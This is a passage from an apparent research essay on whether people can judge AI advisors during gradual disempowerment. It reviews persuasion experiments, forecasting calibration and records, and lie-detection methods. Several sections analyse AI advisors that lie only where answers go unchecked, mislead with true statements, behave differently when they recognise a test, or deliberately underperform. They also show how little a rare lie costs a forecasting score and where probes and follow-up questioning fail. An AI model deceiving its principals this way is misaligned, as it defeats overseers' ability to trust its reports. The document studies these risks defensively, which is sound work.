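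Each participant then discussed five of the puzzles with an advisor by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first four conversations, which established its track record, the advisor argued for the correct answer four times, twice or never, depending on the group. It took the participant's side in two of the four. In the fifth, it always argued against her answer, and the researchers recorded whether she switched.

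The 123 students in Experiment 1 learned the correct answer after each conversation, but the 128 in Experiment 2 did not. In Experiment 3, 420 students were randomly assigned to receive this feedback or not, and about half of them got a one-line hint naming the AI's answer instead of a conversation. Experiment 4 included 386 adults recruited online. Some acted as advisors, and the other 263 made the decisions and all received feedback.

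This table gives the share of participants who adopted the advisor's answer in the fifth round:

| Experiment | Feedback | Advisor had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
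| 3: one-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: AI conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human advisor | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The overall level differs between experiments partly because the fifth puzzle was chosen differently. In Experiments 1 and 2, it was one that the participant was very unsure about. In Experiment 3, it was the one she had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The advisor in Experiment 3 therefore always argued for a false answer in the fifth conversation, even if it had been right in the previous four.

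People who got feedback followed the AI much less if it had been wrong, but its record made no detectable difference to people who got none. In Experiment 3, 97 people talked to the AI and got no feedback. In their fifth conversation, they followed it 48% of the time if it had always been wrong and 38% of the time if it had always been right. This difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that people prefer bad advisors. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with anything from a 10-point advantage for the good advisor to a 30-point advantage for the bad one. Experiment 2 found almost no difference, and in both experiments the contrast with the feedback groups was clear.

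Feedback did not make people fully cautious either. In Experiment 1, 61% of participants followed an advisor after learning four times in a row that it was wrong, significantly more than the estimated 40% or so who would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were. The bad advisor's success was not significantly above chance only in Experiment 3, where people were confident and had feedback.

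In Experiment 4 by Jones and colleagues, 83% of the people who disagreed with the AI in their first conversation switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those who disagreed with a human advisor. Trust in the AI seemed to start high and fall when it failed, although Jones and colleagues had expected participants to be wary at first and to trust the AI more as it gave good advice. The planned test found no significant rise in trust after a run of good advice, but a later analysis that compared similar mixtures of true and false claims did find a significant rise, from 74% to 90%. Five short conversations are a poor test of whether reliance grows over months.

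Experiment 4 also produced overall success rates of 83% for AI advisors and 65% for human advisors. These rates include all five conversations, even those in which the advisor agreed with the participant, so they overstate how often advisors changed participants' minds. Human advisors gained little from a good record, perhaps because they knew no more about the puzzles than anyone else and explained even the correct answers badly.

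### Suspicion without a change in behaviour

In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, without feedback, the AI persuaded people 81% of the time when it argued for the truth but only 48% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. Yet in the fifth conversation, people who had resisted false claims followed the advisor as readily as anyone else. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

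This resistance also depended heavily on how confident people were. Across the four experiments, true claims were about 17 percentage points more persuasive than false ones to people who were 90% confident in their own answer, but only about one point more persuasive to people who were 50% confident. Participants were at least 90% confident in about a fifth of their original answers, but 45% of those answers were wrong. People who enjoy thinking hard were slightly more difficult to persuade, but people who said they knew more physics, logic or probability were not.

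People's ratings of the advisor sometimes reflected its accuracy better than their decisions did. After Experiment 2, in which nobody received feedback, participants estimated on a seven-point scale how often the advisor had said something incorrect. They rated the advisor that was always wrong 4.0 and the one that was always right 3.0, but they had followed both about equally often.

They also couldn't tell why an advisor was wrong. The AI could have answered the puzzles correctly, but the researchers had instructed it to argue for a particular answer and allowed it to lie. After Experiment 1, participants rated the advisor that was always wrong about as likely to have made honest errors (an average of 5.7 out of 7) as to have been told to mislead them (5.9). In Experiment 3, people without feedback rated the bad advisor as more deceptive than the good one, but they still followed it.

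The difference matters because the two faults call for different responses. If an owner thinks her advisor made an honest mistake, she may reasonably give it better data and ask again. If it is deceiving her, asking again only gives it another chance to mislead her, and she should look for information elsewhere.

### Studies in which people adjusted without feedback

Jones and colleagues had predicted that people would learn something even without feedback, because participants in older studies had done so. In one from 2000, Yaniv and Kleinberger asked people to guess the years of historical events and gave them advice as a year and a range. Participants didn't need to know when the US Constitution was signed to see that 1450 was a terrible guess, or that a range from 1100 to 2020 meant the advisor had no idea. A guess close to the truth might also help them remember the date. Two-choice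 puzzles offer fewer such clues, and an AI in conversation can explain away an answer that looks odd.

In 2021, Pescetelli and Yeung found that people came to trust advisors who confidently agreed with them. This is more sensible than it sounds. Suppose that a person gets 70% of a set of two-choice questions right on her own, and that her errors are independent of her advisor's. An advisor who is right 90% of the time agrees with her when both are right or both are wrong:

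0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

An advisor who tosses a coin agrees with the person they advise only 50% of the time. That person can therefore gradually tell the coin-tosser from a reliable advisor without ever learning a correct answer.

Jones and colleagues deliberately removed this clue. For the first four conversations, they chose two puzzles that the participant had got right and two that she had got wrong, and every advisor agreed with her on exactly two. Participants could learn about the advisor only from what it said, so the experiments probably understate how well people can judge advisors on subjects they know something about.

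But agreement is a misleading clue for people who are usually wrong. If a person is right only 40% of the time, the good advisor agrees with her 42% of the time and the coin-tosser agrees half the time, so the worse advisor looks better. An advisor that flatters her by always agreeing looks best, whatever her own accuracy. An owner who wants to use agreement to test her advisor on whether she is still in control would have to know that her own opinion on that question is more reliable than a coin toss. She can't assume this if the loss of control is as gradual as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

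### Persuasion by the number of claims

The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues used political opinions instead of puzzles. In three of the four experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

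AI was more persuasive than every group of people it was tested against, including the winners of a persuasion tournament and professional canvassers. One group was 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. Forty-three of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and studying its replies, but they were still less persuasive than the AI when they returned. They matched it only when the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as they did.

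That restriction cut the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the human and AI groups, the total number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved, and was a better predictor than the number of accurate claims. Listeners were barely more likely to feel that a persuader had "lied or made things up" when a larger share of the persuader's claims were inaccurate (the correlation was 0.05). Inaccurate claims were associated with the feeling of having learned a lot as strongly as accurate ones were.

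This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that participants had trouble detecting falsehoods on subjects they were unsure about. Hackenburg and colleagues' results are less alarming in other respects. The AI's effect on opinions was much smaller than in the puzzle experiments, and it had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. It was still larger than the effect of human persuaders, which was no longer detectable.

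In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised about 21 pence more per person and professional canvassers about 7 pence more, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation several months later. So a single conversation with a persuasive AI may do little lasting harm. But an owner talks to her advisor every week, and the researchers left open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

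### When an AI corrects a human advisor

Most people will probably get some AI advice second-hand, from a doctor, accountant or minister who has consulted a system they never see. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi et al., 2026) studied whom people trust in such cases. Its 157 participants played students asking an academic advisor for a course schedule. In some versions, the advisor missed that one of the courses was not allowed. The advisor then corrected the error without AI, asked an AI to check the schedule, or worked under an AI that flagged mistakes automatically. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

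The errors reduced people's trust in the human advisor and their willingness to come back. Catching the errors did not make people trust the AI more, and whether the advisor had asked for the AI's help made no significant difference. The study averaged about 26 people in each of six conditions, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Trust in the advisor fell least when the AI monitored automatically, but that difference could have been due to chance.

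People respond to an error they can see, but they may draw conclusions only about the person who presents it. If a minister passes on bad forecasts from an AI system, voters may replace the minister and leave the system in place. Good forecasts could likewise improve the minister's reputation while the public learns nothing about the system.

### Why experience gives little protection against a false reassurance

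The participants in Jones and colleagues' feedback groups learned the truth within minutes, from a source they had no reason to doubt. An owner who asks whether she is losing control of her company would rarely get such feedback. She may wait years for the result, and people might then dispute it. For example, if a board approves every proposal from its AI system, directors may disagree about whether the board is delegating sensibly or no longer governs.

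Some forecasts can never be checked. Suppose the advisor warns the owner that she will lose her company if she signs a new contract, and she refuses to sign. She keeps the company but will never know whether the warning was correct. If the advisor instead tells her the contract is safe and she signs, she may eventually find out that the advisor was wrong, but by then she may no longer have the power to dismiss it.

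Her experience with other questions could even make things worse. A likely danger is an advisor that gives good answers where people can check them and bad ones where they can't. The closest match in Experiment 3 is the advisor that was right four times and then argued for a falsehood. It talked 67% of people out of a correct answer they were very confident about when they had received feedback confirming its good record, compared with 38% when they had received no feedback. The groups had only about 50 people each, but the result makes sense because feedback gives people a good reason to believe an advisor that is usually right, even though it protects them from one that is bad at everything.

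The comparison has several limits. The evidence about advice without feedback comes entirely from students at one American university, since all the decision-makers in the online sample received feedback. The students had no financial reason to get the puzzles right, and they had all five conversations in one sitting. The AI in those experiments, GPT-4.5, is now obsolete and was instructed to persuade people by any means, whereas a commercial advisor would more often be wrong by accident. Jones and colleagues expect similar results for other scientific and reasoning questions, but they don't know whether this would hold for politics or ethics, where people have strong views.

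Whether people are losing control to AI is partly a political question. Some people will reject a reassuring answer because they already distrust technology companies, and others will accept it because they like using the technology. Both groups can react this way without noticing whether the advisor is reliable. Owners and governments also have much more at stake than the students did, so they can take months over a decision and pay people to argue against the advice.

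Jones and colleagues gave participants either immediate, authoritative feedback or none. Real feedback often falls between these, such as a rumour from a colleague or a newspaper report that contradicts the advisor, and people may learn something from it. The experiments therefore support the fairly narrow conclusion that people who use an advisor without testing it, and judge it by how its answers sound, are unlikely to discover that it is wrong about their loss of control. Deliberate testing is more promising because testers can choose questions whose answers they will learn from another source.

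## Calibration and what a forecasting record can show

Forecasts are a natural way to test an advisor because they can be checked against events, whatever the advisor says. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud called AI advice the biggest reason for hope about gradual disempowerment, to the extent that the AIs are aligned with the people they advise and can forecast what will be good for them. A record of past forecasts is direct evidence of forecasting ability, but it is less clear what it shows about alignment.

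### How to score a forecaster

An advisor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things happen, so that about 80% of the claims it gives 80% prove true. The simplest way to check is a reliability table, which groups forecasts by the stated probability. Here is an invented record of 370 forecasts:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 11 | 11% |
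| 30% | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| 50% | 50 | 24 | 48% |
| 70% | 60 | 40 | 67% |
| 90% | 100 | 80 | 80% |

This advisor is well calibrated except when it is nearly certain, when it is overconfident. The last row is convincing only because it includes many forecasts. If the advisor had made ten forecasts at 90% and got two wrong, that would be very weak evidence of overconfidence, since a perfectly calibrated advisor would get at least two out of ten wrong about 26% of the time.

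The Brier score reduces a whole record to one number. An event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If events in the last row really happen 80% of the time, an advisor that says 90% can expect to score

0.8 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.17

and an advisor that says 80% can expect

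0.8 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.16

The penalty for a wrong probability is always the square of the error, here 0.1² = 0.01. An advisor whose only goal is a good expected score therefore does best by reporting its actual estimate.

Luck can hide a difference of 0.01 over many forecasts. Suppose an advisor gives a 90% probability to events that happen 80% of the time. It takes about 86 resolved forecasts to distinguish it from an advisor whose 90% forecasts are accurate, using a two-sided test with a 5% chance of flagging a calibrated advisor and an 80% chance of detecting the overconfident one. If the events happened 85% of the time, it would take about 316. The forecasts also need to be independent, which twenty forecasts about the same election would not be.

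Good calibration doesn't require insight into particular cases. Suppose that 60 of 200 company owners will lose control of their companies within ten years, and an advisor knows only this base rate. It tells every owner that her chance is 30%. The advisor is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.21, but it doesn't identify which owners are at higher risk. A better advisor tells 50 owners 90% and the other 150 owners 10%, and 45 of the first group and 15 of the second lose control. This advisor is also perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is better, at 0.09.

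Poor calibration is also fairly easy to correct from outside. If events that an advisor rates 90% likely happen 80% of the time, a tester can read its 90% as 80%. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that a statistical correction of this kind improved AI forecasters' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. But the tester has to work out the correction from resolved questions, and it may be wrong for other kinds of questions.

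### How AI compares with skilled forecasters

In October 2025, superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accuracy, were still clearly ahead of AI on ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Their Brier score was 0.081, against 0.101 for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI points out that models can't have seen the answers in training, because ForecastBench asks about events that haven't happened yet.

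By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, which often call for judgement about one-off events.

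Metaculus runs live tournaments in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. It uses a different scoring rule, under which zero means that the teams did equally well and a negative score means that the professionals won. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' scores per question:

| Season | Bots against professionals |
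|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the last one about 94% of the time. Still, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer. In the spring, Metaculus found that the professionals had done better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

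On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that one man in Texas built the winner in under 150 hours. The cup's entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had already compared such tournament successes to exhibition results.

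Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the matter, disputes the claim of parity on ForecastBench. It objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams, and rarely updated their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute agrees that its comparison gets less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

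Good Judgment's other complaint, which is more relevant to disempowerment, is that ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for some questions. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard, found that 442 had done worse than the price they were shown. After a correction for the number of tests, none had demonstrably beaten it, including the superforecasters. A system can therefore score well on these questions largely by copying the market price, but there is no well-informed market on whether people will permanently lose control to AI.

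Even so, the live tournaments suggest that the best AI systems are now about as good as skilled people at forecasting questions that resolve within a few months.

### Too few comparable cases

There is no past case of society-wide disempowerment to score forecasts against, and waiting for the outcome wouldn't help much. Suppose advisor A puts the chance of a permanent loss of control by 2040 at 5%, and advisor B puts it at 20%. If 2040 arrives without a loss, A will have given that outcome a 95% chance and B an 80% chance, a ratio of only about 1.19. Someone who started with no preference between them would then favour A by 54 to 46. If the loss does happen, the evidence will favour B by four to one, but it will be too late to act on it.

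One remedy is to score forecasters on short-range questions related to the distant one. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about long-term risks to humanity in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and included questions that would resolve sooner. By mid-2025, 38 of these had resolved, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate overall. If two groups with equal records disagree about the year 2100, we can't use those records to decide which group to believe. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows what a public record for AI advisors could look like. It lists forecasts and reasoning from three AI companies beside those of experts and the Metaculus community, and notes which questions have since resolved.

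Short-range questions will expose an advisor that doesn't understand the present, but they are much worse at exposing one that misses a slow slide. Say there is a 1% chance each quarter that a country takes some irreversible step towards disempowerment. Over ten years, or 40 quarters, the chance is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

An advisor that forecasts 0% every quarter adds only 0.01² = 0.0001 to its expected Brier score, and its record will look excellent until the step occurs.

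Some habits that help bots win tournaments make this worse. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots tells them to put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly, which is good advice for a question that closes in three months. Bot-makers also set a minimum and maximum for forecasts, since one confident mistake can erase a season's gains. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, 38% of the winners in one tournament did this. A bot with a 2% minimum has to give the same forecast for a danger of one in a hundred as for one in ten thousand.

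Skilled forecasters can see further ahead. In a 2015 study, superforecasters were as reliable at telling which events would happen 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were at 60 days. That is an impressive gain of 240 days, but gradual disempowerment could take decades. In the report on the Metaculus Cup, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic said he thought human judgement still had an edge over periods of years, though nobody has had time to test this rigorously.

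A good general record may not carry over even to short-range questions about AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' famous Millennium Problems that year. Alexander says some experts see the misses as one big correlated error, which may not continue. Others suspect that starting from historical base rates works badly for AI, though it works almost everywhere else. If they are right, the winner of the Metaculus Cup may be especially weak on AI, the subject that forecasts of disempowerment depend on most.

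### Models that have read only old books

Long-range forecasts take too long to score, unless the tester already knows the outcome and the forecaster doesn't. Telling a modern AI to pretend it is 1913 doesn't work. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study that measured a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to pretend not to know an outcome. An alternative is to train a model from scratch on text from before some date. A model trained only on text from before 1914 could forecast which European monarchies would last until 1938, and a tester could score its answers immediately.

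*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces one such model, trained on Polish text from before 1918, and describes others, including ChronoGPT, with yearly versions from 1999 to 2024, and Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. TiMaGPT is a series of twelve small English models with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022. Its developers built it so that a model used for forecasting couldn't have been trained on information from the period it forecasts.

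It is hard to keep later text out of a model's training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for leaks in TypewriterLM, a model trained on English from before 1913, with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about a later event suggests that modern text got into the training data. A wrong answer is evidence against a leak only if the model can recall earlier events, since otherwise it may just have poor recall. According to the paper, using a present-day AI to help select and mark the answers also biased the results towards events that the AI can recall.

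A model's knowledge can also thin out before its stated cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) measured how unexpected accounts of each year before and after 1840 were to a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff. The accounts became gradually more unexpected, starting before 1840, because the court chronicles that dominated the training text for that period stopped in 1820. The model therefore had less information about the 1830s than its cutoff implied. Anyone who scored its forecasts for the 1840s would be testing a model whose information was up to twenty years old.

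These tests measure the models' knowledge, not their forecasting skill. If one of the models did forecast well over 25 years, that would be real evidence that a language model can learn something about long-run change from text, and the evidence could include cases in which guilds, churches or aristocracies lost their influence. But the owner's advisor is a different system from TypewriterLM. TypewriterLM is small, with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers set in training), and it was trained on 54 billion tokens, or word fragments, of old English-language text, which is very little by modern standards. The advisor's training data also covers what has happened since that text was written. The people who choose the test questions also know which developments of 1913 turned out to matter, and may ask about those.

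### Disagreement about what counts

To score a forecast, people have to agree on what happened. Suppose an advisor tells 100 owners that each has a 30% chance of losing control of her company within five years. After five years, one auditor counts an owner as in control if she can legally dismiss the managing system, and finds that 10 have lost control. Another counts an owner as in control only if she has reversed at least one of the system's decisions, and finds that 50 have lost control. The advisor's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.13 by the first standard, which is quite good, and 0.29 by the second, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%. The scores differ only because the auditors define "control" differently.

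Davidson and Pettit, who mean different things by control, could likewise mark the same forecast about a whole society differently.

People can reduce the problem by fixing the criteria before anyone makes a forecast. For example, they could ask, "On 1 March 2030, will the shareholders be able to replace the managing system within 30 days, without its help, in a drill run by an outside firm?" Then nobody, including the advisor and the company that sells it, can reinterpret the question after seeing the answer. This seems clearly worth doing, and it requires no new technology.

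However, a fixed question covers only what its writers thought of. The shareholders might pass the drill in 2030 and still never use their power, because all their information about the company comes from the system. Companies might also learn to pass drills. If the question's writers ask an AI which criteria to use, they give it some influence over how it is tested.

Forecasting tournaments avoid much of this trouble by leaving out the awkward cases. For its spring comparison, Metaculus used only questions that it hadn't annulled and that had no problems with their resolution. That is sensible for comparing bots with people, but it means that the resulting record consists of clear cases, and a gradual loss of control is unlikely to be one. (Which signs of disempowerment people should track is a separate question.)

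### Forecasts about policies nobody chose

When an owner heeds a warning, for example by refusing to sign a contract, nobody can check whether the warning was right, and this distorts the advisor's record. Suppose an advisor assesses 100 proposals and warns against 40, and the owner drops all 40. The record then covers only the 60 it approved. If the advisor had invented a danger in every proposal that would reduce the company's use of AI, those false warnings would never count against it.

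Forecasters can make conditional forecasts, such as the chance that the owner will still control the company in 2030 if she keeps a human veto. This forecast is scored only if she keeps the veto. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and they were working on a better measure.

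A correct conditional forecast can also mislead an owner who wants to know what a human veto would cause. Companies that keep a veto may be the ones whose owners were already firmly in control, so they would do well even if the veto achieved nothing. An AI could instead forecast outcomes with and without the veto for every combination of the other relevant facts. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person but manageable for a machine. Alexander says that at least one company tries something like this, but that there are no studies of how well it works.

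The Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game, because a researcher can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. The tests could show how much worse AI is at causal forecasts than at ordinary ones, though no one knows whether the gap would be the same in a real economy. A business owner could make some minor decisions at random, so that she occasionally tries what the advisor warned against. She would be foolish to do this with a contract that might make her lose the company permanently.

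### When the advisor knows it is being marked

A tournament question is easy to recognise. Metaculus's standard prompt for yes-or-no questions tells the model that it is a professional forecaster interviewing for a job, then gives it the exact resolution criteria and today's date. An owner's question about whether things are still all right at the company sounds different. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that good behaviour under one kind of oversight may not carry over to situations with other incentives or less monitoring. They base this on experiments in which models deceived people or tampered with their own rewards, though they don't estimate how often deployed systems behave this way.

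Testers can hide scored questions in ordinary conversations. This should work fairly well for questions about suppliers or interest rates, because the advisor can't tell which answers testers will check. It works badly for the most important question, which is whether humans will lose control. However well testers disguise that question, an advisor clever enough to forecast the loss can also work out from the subject that nobody will score its answer until decades have passed without a loss of control or the loss has become irreversible.

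An advisor can lie on a scored question with little effect on its average score if it does so rarely. Suppose it answers 199 of 200 questions honestly, but on the other it believes that a merger has a 60% chance of making the owner lose control and tells her 5%. If its belief is accurate, the lie adds 0.55² = 0.3025 to the expected penalty on that question, or about 0.0015 to the average over all 200. That is less than a tenth of the improvement that Metaculus got from correcting its bots' calibration. So small a penalty would hardly deter an advisor that benefits from the merger, and no one who looked only at its average score would notice the lie.

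### Competence without honesty

A poor record is a good reason to reject an advisor, because a system that can't forecast ordinary events a few months ahead probably can't foresee disempowerment either. A good record justifies confidence in the advisor's competence on similar questions, meaning those with clear criteria, short horizons and plenty of precedents. An owner could sensibly use a system with the Metaculus Cup winner's record to judge whether a law will pass or a supplier will go bankrupt. She can be more confident if the record comes from live questions scored by somebody else.

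The record tells her much less about honesty where the advisor's interests, or its developer's, conflict with hers. If two advisors are equally skilled, but one is always honest and the other lies only when lying would serve those interests and nobody will check, they will produce the same record on questions that people do check. The record therefore can't raise the odds that she has the honest one. It is still better evidence than the perfect score that Roxanne gave her fuel gauge, because real events determined the results, not the advisor. But it is evidence of forecasting skill, which a dishonest advisor also needs.

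A good record may even make a dishonest advisor more dangerous, as the puzzle experiments by Jones and colleagues suggested. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance they can independently justify. Routine successes widen the gap, and severe failures may be too rare to close it. To learn whether an advisor is honest, testers would have to give it a reason to lie about questions whose answers they already know.

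## Honesty and the methods for checking it

An honest advisor asserts only what it believes and doesn't try to create false beliefs through what it leaves out or emphasises. Because honesty depends on what the advisor believes, a dishonest advisor may still have an excellent forecasting record, and an honest one may forecast badly. Scholars dispute whether AI systems have beliefs in the human sense, but testing for honesty only requires that a system have an answer that guides the rest of its behaviour, even if it tells the user something else.

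An advisor can lack any one of accuracy, calibration and honesty while having the other two. Suppose a business owner asks which of her 100 suppliers will survive the year. One advisor knows only that about half of such firms fail, so it gives each a 50% chance. It is honest and calibrated but not accurate, because its answers don't help her tell the firms apart. A second advisor predicts every outcome correctly but really is unsure, and never reports more than 60% confidence. It is accurate and honest but badly calibrated. A third wants her to keep buying from the firms it expects to fail, so it reports the reverse of its real estimates. Its analysis happens to be backwards, so the figures it gives her are accurate and calibrated, but it is dishonest because it lied about what it expected for every supplier.

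The third case is far-fetched, but anyone who checked the advisor's answers only against events would trust it completely. To catch it, they would need to know what it believed.

### Misleading people with true statements

An advisor can also deceive the owner without saying anything false. Suppose she asks about a new contract. The advisor truthfully replies that the supplier has met every deadline for nine years, that the price is below the market rate and that 40 competitors have signed, but it doesn't mention that the contract lets the supplier's software approve its own renewal.

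Roger's condition of baseline alignment covers egregious lying and tampering with measurements, but Douglas replied that much harm doesn't require outright lies. He wrote that much of the damage from unethical business and mass manipulation comes from hard optimisation for some goal, and from situations that strongly reward people for twisting the facts in ways that are technically not false. For example, a company that tests thousands of sales pages and keeps the one that sells best may mislead customers without publishing a false sentence, and without anyone there intending to mislead. The AI police that Roger imagined would miss this if they looked only for false statements.

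Roger answered that shareholders already know little about what their companies do, yet companies serve them fairly well. That is a fair point about owners, who can at least judge the returns, but it is less reassuring about the contract, because the owner will get good returns until the renewal.

Presentation can sway people even when both sides have the same facts. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read an argument between two AIs about who committed the crime in a detective story. The researchers told the AIs not to invent facts, then rewrote one side in a slanted style, such as by adding length or professional jargon. They slanted the case against the innocent suspect as often as the case against the culprit. Verdicts moved towards the slanted side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9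 to 14.2). Ordinary rhetoric would probably have less effect, because the researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. One of the four styles also relied on faulty logic, so the result doesn't measure selection and emphasis alone.

### What lie detectors can be tested on

Most research on detecting dishonesty in AI focuses more narrowly on lies. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, count a statement as a lie if it is false and the model believes it to be false. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a working definition in which a reply is a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. Neither definition covers omissions, such as the advisor's failure to mention the renewal clause.

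Cooney and her or his colleagues work at the UK's AI Security Institute.

They tested four ways of detecting lies on models that had instructions to lie, and then on 13 versions of two models that they had trained to hide something. Some of these, for instance, believed that the user was a woman but denied knowing it. Others deliberately did badly at maths questions in English. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is no better than chance:

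| Method | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated follow-up questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Reading internal states during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Reading internal states after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| AI judge reading the written reasoning | – | 0.82 |

The second column matters more for an advisor, because an advisor with its own reasons to lie would do so without being told to. But to label an answer as a lie, the testers must know what the model believes, and finding that out is itself a form of lie detection. They can therefore study only lying models whose actual beliefs show up somewhere.

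Other researchers' test models may not have been lying. A model trained to say the sky is green might believe it, or might repeat it automatically. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them believed the truth they were supposed to be hiding.

### Asking again in other ways

The simplest way to check an advisor is to ask it more questions. Rewording the same question may expose guessing, but not a consistent lie. An examiner can instead follow a suspect answer with 50 yes-or-no questions on other subjects and record how strongly the advisor leans towards yes or no on each. A small statistical classifier then checks these results for a pattern that accompanied lies in earlier examples.

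This assumes that lying affects the next answers, and in much the same way for every kind of lie. The second assumption looks false. The method's accuracy fell to chance on the trained liars, and it also did poorly on models that were merely instructed to keep the user's sex secret. It had apparently learned to recognise lies about general knowledge.

Indirect questions look more promising. One of the models that denied knowing the user's sex was asked to translate into French a sentence about going to the bakery. French marks the speaker's sex in such a sentence, and the model used the feminine forms. Across many questions like this, the newer of the two models acted on its hidden belief about the user in its answer or written reasoning 78% of the time, and the older one did so 60% of the time. Cooney and colleagues used these questions to confirm that the belief was real, but an owner could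 use the same approach. If her advisor says that her votes decide who runs the company, she could ask in a separate conversation whose consent a buyer would need. If the advisor names the software supplier, she has found a contradiction to investigate.

Testers have to trust the AI again when they decide what it believes. They usually treat the answer a model gives under neutral conditions as its real belief, and with trivia they can confirm that this answer is correct. If the owner asks a neutral question about whether she is losing control, she has only the advisor's word that the reply is sincere. Contradictory answers would still be informative, but consistent ones would be much less so.

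### Reading internal states

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples which patterns of activations go with lies. Relying on a probe means assuming that the model represents whether it is being honest, that the probe can read this, and that the lies in the examples resemble those that matter here, which a highly capable system would tell to protect aims of its own that it acquired in training. Nobody has examples of such lies. Probes also need access to the model's internals, which a user who only exchanges text with an AI advisor doesn't have.

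*Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes on AI agents, some of them secretly pursuing a side task, as they carried out computer tasks. Testers asked follow-up questions about each step, such as whether the agent had acted towards a hidden side task, and the probe read the model's internal state. On one large model, Kimi K3, two probe designs scored between 0.97 and 0.99, where the score is the chance that a probe ranks a random case of sabotage above a random innocent case. Two other designs scored only 0.73 to 0.85 on the same model, so performance depends heavily on the probe's design.

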